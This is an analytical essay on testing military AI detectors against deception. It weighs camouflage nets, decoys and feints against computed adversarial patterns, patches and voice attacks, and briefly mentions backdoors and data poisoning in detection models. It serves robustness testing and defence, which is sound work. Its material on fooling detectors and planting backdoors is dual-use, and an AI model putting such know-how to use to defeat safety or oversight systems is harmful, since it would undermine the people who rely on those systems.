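Most people would agree that a test should cover what opponents are likely to do. To work that out, Zhang and colleagues recommend asking whether an enemy wants to interfere with the system, what it could plausibly do, what that would cost, and which countermeasures the defender has and what those would cost.

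A rare attack can still deserve a test if it does enough harm. In a hypothetical enemy force, 60 of every 100 vehicles travel under nets, which raise the detector's miss rate by 20 percentage points, and one in 100 wears computed paint, which raises it by 70. The nets then cause 12 extra misses per 100 vehicles and the paint causes 0.7. Testers with time for only one of the two should choose nets, unless missing a painted vehicle does more than 17 times as much harm as missing one under a net, as it might if the painted vehicles are mobile missile launchers. The answer also changes once defenders make the nets ineffective, because the enemy then has more reason to try paint.

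The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. But cyber defence does not stop an enemy from covering a truck with a camouflage net. As cyber defence improves, physical deception therefore accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

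American manuals, however, describe what American officers learn. Testers need evidence about the Chinese or Russian army's own training and equipment to predict what its units will do.

### What Chinese planners write and practise

Singer and Graham describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired on what looked like the Red side's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue's guns began moving to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and imitated the signals that real units give off. These drew Blue's fire, which gave away the positions of Blue's guns.

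The explanation came from the winning commander. It does not specify how many shots hit decoys or how much the software contributed to the mistake. Blue had AI-assisted targeting, but human observers might have chosen the same targets.

Chinese military writers call this field "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the newspaper PLA Daily named data, algorithms and computing power as its three targets. Attacks on data include coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, along with its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that keep the enemy's processors busy. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists adversarial attacks and backdoors, hidden faults that an attacker plants in a model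 and triggers later.

This supports only a weaker version of the premise, since the writers recommend both deception and computation. But most of the training that Singer and Graham report is physical. In August 2023, for example, a drone regiment had to tell real targets from fake ones. Many of the products they describe are also physical, including camouflage nets, multispectral coverings and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. But one company, RealAI, sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool a model, which could help an attacker as well as a defender. Troops' training and the products they can buy are better evidence of their likely behaviour than a list in a journal, although an army has little reason to publicise work on a captured enemy model.

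### Are ordinary methods cheaper and more effective?

In RAND's study, Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that ordinary methods of hiding can be cheaper and more practical than computed attacks, and are often more effective. Their experiments support this only in part, because they compared the two directly only for voice recognition. In that test, static and a lower sampling rate did more damage than an attack designed for another type of software. For cameras, they report no flights with the Jeep covered by a net or tarpaulin. Their conclusion there is a judgement about feasibility, based on how hard it was to make patches work from the air.

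Even for voices, the balance may be changing. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer attack that succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when researchers played it aloud, and 34 to 68 per cent of the time against models it was not designed for. They add that such tests usually take place in quiet rooms, with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. When they sent recordings over a real radio link, heavy static made transcription software fail on both altered and unaltered clips.

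Alhajjar, a mathematician at West Point, argues against the sceptics in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (2022). Noise that fools a classifier rarely arises by chance, so civilians might seldom encounter it. But military systems operate where the other side controls much of the environment and has "the time, energy, and ability" to build such attacks. That is a good reason to expect a capable army could use them. However, the same army could put its time and energy into better decoys, and we can't tell from this argument which it would prefer.

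Field reports cannot settle the question, because they may undercount computed patterns. The designs in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* use ordinary woodland, urban or desert colours, so a photograph of a soldier wearing one would probably look like a photograph of any other soldier.

Histories of deception favor successes, because successes make better stories. If armies tried conditioning 100 times and it worked ten times, historians might write about eight of the successes and four of the failures. A reader would conclude that conditioning works two thirds of the time. Research on computed attacks has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples. Testers can take ideas from both sources, but they have to measure the success rates themselves.

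### Do benchmark scores predict how a detector copes with deception?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives one reason for doubt. It reports that methods that protect models against synthetic changes brought little or no consistent improvement on shifts in real photographs, and that even training on 1,000 times more data fell far short of closing the gap.

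The paper also recommends taking a model's ordinary accuracy into account. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of ordinary images and 60 per cent of shifted ones right, and a second, trained for robustness, gets 90 and 70 per cent. If models typically gain a point on shifted images for every point on ordinary ones, the second model's 10-point lead on shifted images is no more than expected from its ordinary accuracy, and the robustness training may have contributed nothing.

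Benchmark scores are still somewhat informative, however. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 defended models under conditions that included 23 shifts in the images. Resistance to attack fell by 18 to 31 per cent on average, depending on the dataset and the norm. But under many of the shifts, the models that resisted best on the original images also resisted best on the new ones.

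The two results are compatible because they measure different things. *OODRobustBench* measures whether a defence against pixel changes still works on unfamiliar images, while the 2020 paper measures whether such a defence helps a model recognise unfamiliar images in the first place. The 2020 paper's question is closer to the problem that a net or a coat of paint creates.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) give a mathematical account of why the defence may not help. Their simplified classifier uses two cues, a reliable one that always goes with the correct label and a misleading one that usually does in training but may not in use. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* suggests a possible misleading cue, the letter Z that Russia has painted on vehicles in Ukraine. It would be an obvious cue for a detector, but a crew can paint over it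 in minutes.

For a classifier that sorts vehicles into military and civilian by their shape and the presence of a Z, the formula is

accuracy = Φ((m ± t · n) / √(m + t² · n))

Here m and n measure how clearly the shape and the Z separate the two classes, and t is the weight the classifier gives to the Z. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. The sign is plus when the Z points to the right class and minus when it points to the wrong one. With m and n both set to 1, the results are:

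| Weight on the Z | Accuracy when the Z is right | Accuracy when the Z is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 79% |
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The classifier in the top row would score higher on a test with images like the training set, but an enemy who paints over every Z would reduce it to guessing. According to Wang and colleagues, training on adversarial changes can increase a model's reliance on the misleading cue. But when the training data were only moderately one-sided, training on changes limited by the max norm reduced that reliance under a wide range of conditions. It also helped with very one-sided data if the reliable cue was easier to learn. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, so the results explain how training could help or harm but do not predict the effect on a drone's detector.

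Training on benchmark perturbations can also help against some physical attacks. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call changes to every pixel impractical in the physical world, but they trained a detector on images that combined such changes, of at most 4/255 per pixel, with small computed patches. In tests on finding people, the detector's average precision (mAP for a single class) was 60.2 and 56.4 against two computed clothing patterns, one of which resembles ordinary camouflage. The first score was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. Training on patches alone worked poorly against such patterns, and doubling the size of the patches made the detector much less robust.

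A change that no enemy can make in the field may therefore still be useful for training a detector, but that does not make it a good final test. The study covered computed patterns, which add misleading cues. Nets and branches also hide the real cues, and training cannot help a detector see a gun barrel that a net covers completely.

### Why the camouflage and decal results do not settle it

In the TNO experiment, real camouflage lowered a detector's mAP by almost 30 points, while the printed decals hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than an ordinary design. These results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that nets work more than ten times as well as computed patterns.

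The TNO figure is a drop in a score that depends heavily on identifying the type of vehicle, whereas the decal figure is the share of vehicles missed. Only the decal study had a matched control. Camouflage can cover a whole vehicle, while each decal covered four square metres. A fair comparison would test camouflage and decals on the same vehicles at the same sites, with the same detector and a similar budget.

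Researchers could test whether benchmarks predict failures under camouflage by ranking a group of detectors by benchmark score and by how many netted vehicles they miss, then comparing the rankings. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 with 20 detectors, or about 0.88 with five, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The closest existing evidence is a study of 61 detectors that found no correlation between resistance to corruption and resistance to attack, but it did not include camouflage.

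Doctrine is the richer threat model for feints, because a benchmark score based on detection errors cannot show that a feint has drawn a drone to the wrong river crossing.

### Is camouflage just another distribution shift?

A detector processes images of a truck under a new net and a truck under fresh snow in the same way, and both differ from its training data. If camouflage does nothing more than create such differences, testers could add some nets to their usual tests of distribution shift and would not need the deception manuals.

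This is largely right for nets and paint, provided the testers allow for an enemy who chooses the conditions. A detector might miss 5 per cent of vehicles in each of nine types of terrain and 55 per cent in a tenth. Its average miss rate would be 10 per cent, but an enemy who discovered the weakness and parked only in the tenth would escape detection more than half the time. Testers can account for this by reporting the miss rate in the worst terrain as well as the average, which requires no knowledge of doctrine.

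The objection is weaker for deceptions that unfold over time. Unlike snow, an attacker can repeat a harmless activity at the same hour for a month so that defenders stop reacting to it before the real attack. Each image in such a sequence may look ordinary, so a tester who thinks only of unfamiliar images has no reason to stage it.

### Can testers repeat a deception?

Two laboratories running the same benchmark with the same model and settings should get almost the same score, but two crews hanging the same net may get different results. Suppose five crews each cover the same truck, and the detector misses it in 30, 35, 41, 46 and 53 of 100 passes. The average is 41, with a standard deviation of nine points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about five, so the rest probably comes from how the crews hang the net. If testers used one crew for the first detector and another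 for the second, a ten-point difference might not reflect any difference in the software.

The remedy is to test both detectors against the same crews, preferably on the same footage, and to report the spread as well as the average. Eliminating the variation between crews would be a mistake, because enemy crews vary too. When the detector controls where the drone flies, the footage can't be the same, so testers can repeat only the plan and the starting conditions, and they need more trials.

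Printed patterns need similar care. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on systematically evaluating patch attacks and the factors that affect their success. The same approach suits nets and decoys, which also work at some distances and angles and fail at others. The team also planted a backdoor in a common detection model, which a test with nets and decoys would reveal only if one of them happened to trigger it.

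Zhang and colleagues argue that an enemy can use a computed attack only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model on a known example is easy. They expect decoys to help the defender in the same way, since each false positive that someone recognises becomes a training image. Missed objects don't alert the defender in this way. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and a software update takes hours, but that the time to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

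### The missing worst case

A deception that is used repeatedly is not necessarily the most harmful one available. Certified robustness gives a worst-case guarantee against small pixel changes, but there is no comparable proof for camouflage nets because nobody can specify the set of all possible nets.

Some researchers search for the best deception mathematically. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) treats misleading a robot to a decoy goal as an optimisation problem. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) does something similar for an observer who tries to infer a system's aim from its actions. It defines "diversionary" deception, meant to lead the observer to any wrong conclusion, and "targeted" deception, meant to lead to a particular one. Targeted deception closely resembles the ambiguity-decreasing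 deception in the Army's manual. But any guarantee from such a search holds only under the mathematical model's assumptions, including those about how the observer reasons.

In the field, testers can list combinations of nets, terrain and altitude and report the worst result, but that result may be partly due to luck. If a detector's true miss rate is 20 per cent in each of 120 combinations, and testers make 20 passes for each, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one combination will show a miss rate of 45 per cent or more by luck alone. Testers should therefore repeat the worst few combinations with new passes before reporting them. The result still applies only to the combinations on the list.

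### Writers who have joined the two fields

Officers wrote deception doctrine for use against people, and a few authors have tried to adapt it to machines. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis by a US Marine major, starts from suppression, which means firing at enemy soldiers so that they take cover instead of shooting back. A machine feels no fear, and its designers can remove any drive to protect itself. Strom concludes that future troops will have to master deceiving machines, though they can also jam a drone or shoot it down.

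Strom then proposes a threat model and uses it to compare adversarial examples with data poisoning, on simple classifiers and simulated data. Both attacks come from machine-learning research, although the goal is a battlefield one. The comparison doesn't include nets or decoys, so it cannot show whether they work better than these attacks.

A May 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute combines the two more fully. If a model has learned that warships are grey and container ships are black, blue or green, a new coat of paint might make it label a destroyer as a container ship. The article also proposes removable structures that would change a ship's outline. Because the US Navy cannot examine a Chinese model, its engineers would have to test designs on digital images, using their best guess at that model. The article gives no test results. It also claims that no public research exists on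 attacking radar classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues cite two examples.

Maurin, who also wants to aim deception at machines, notes that not every targeting chain is automated. Much of the planning method works as easily for software as for commanders, since a planner can still ask what action the deceiver wants, which sensors will pick up the deception and what resources it will need. The choice of tricks is harder to transfer, because testers who tried only what might fool an officer would never have somersaulted towards a robot.

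Not everyone who doubts computed perturbations favours doctrine instead. Smith and Ingram write that academic work on adversarial AI often ignores operational conditions and may fail in practice, but they recommend more attention to cyber attacks. Singer and Graham favour regular red-teaming over one-off demonstrations, and want "real and fake" targets in every major exercise. Exercises are a good source of new tricks but are less suitable for measuring their effects, because commanders change several things at once and rarely include a matched control.

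### An opponent who uses both

A capable opponent can use both doctrine and computation. Fang and colleagues argue that effective camouflage should deceive detectors and still convince human observers, and *VFACamou* pursues both aims for clothing seen from drones. The table compares the two threat models and adds an opponent who combines them.

| | Norm-bounded benchmark | Deception doctrine | Combined opponent |
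|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong output for one image | An action, or a failure to act, by whoever decides | The same as in doctrine, with detector errors as one way to achieve it |
| Knowledge | Usually the whole model | The enemy's sensors, habits and beliefs | All of these, plus a captured or substitute model |
| Means | A small change to every pixel | Nets, decoys, false signals and movements of real forces | The same, with some patterns or shapes computed |
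| Time | One image, with no reaction from the defender | Hours to months, with adjustments along the way | The same, plus time to compute and produce new patterns |
| Measure | Robust accuracy or a certificate | What the target did and what it cost each side | Both, with a matched control for each computed part |

Doctrine covers more kinds of failure than the benchmark does, but it doesn't include attacks computed from a detector's gradients. A tester who relied on doctrine alone might try every ordinary camouflage net and miss one that looks the same but has a pattern computed to fool the detector. The benchmark is easy enough to run that engineers can repeat it after every software update to see whether the detector has become easier to attack, which would be impractical with 600 flights.

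Testers can separate the two parts of a combined attack by filming the same vehicles bare, under a net with randomly arranged camouflage colours, and under an otherwise identical net with an optimised arrangement. If the detector misses 8, 41 and 55 of 100 vehicles respectively, the random net accounts for 33 extra misses and the optimisation for another 14. After the defenders retrain the detector on ordinary nets, the figures might be 8, 12 and 40. A test with ordinary nets alone would then make the problem look almost solved, although the optimised net would still hide 40 of 100 vehicles.
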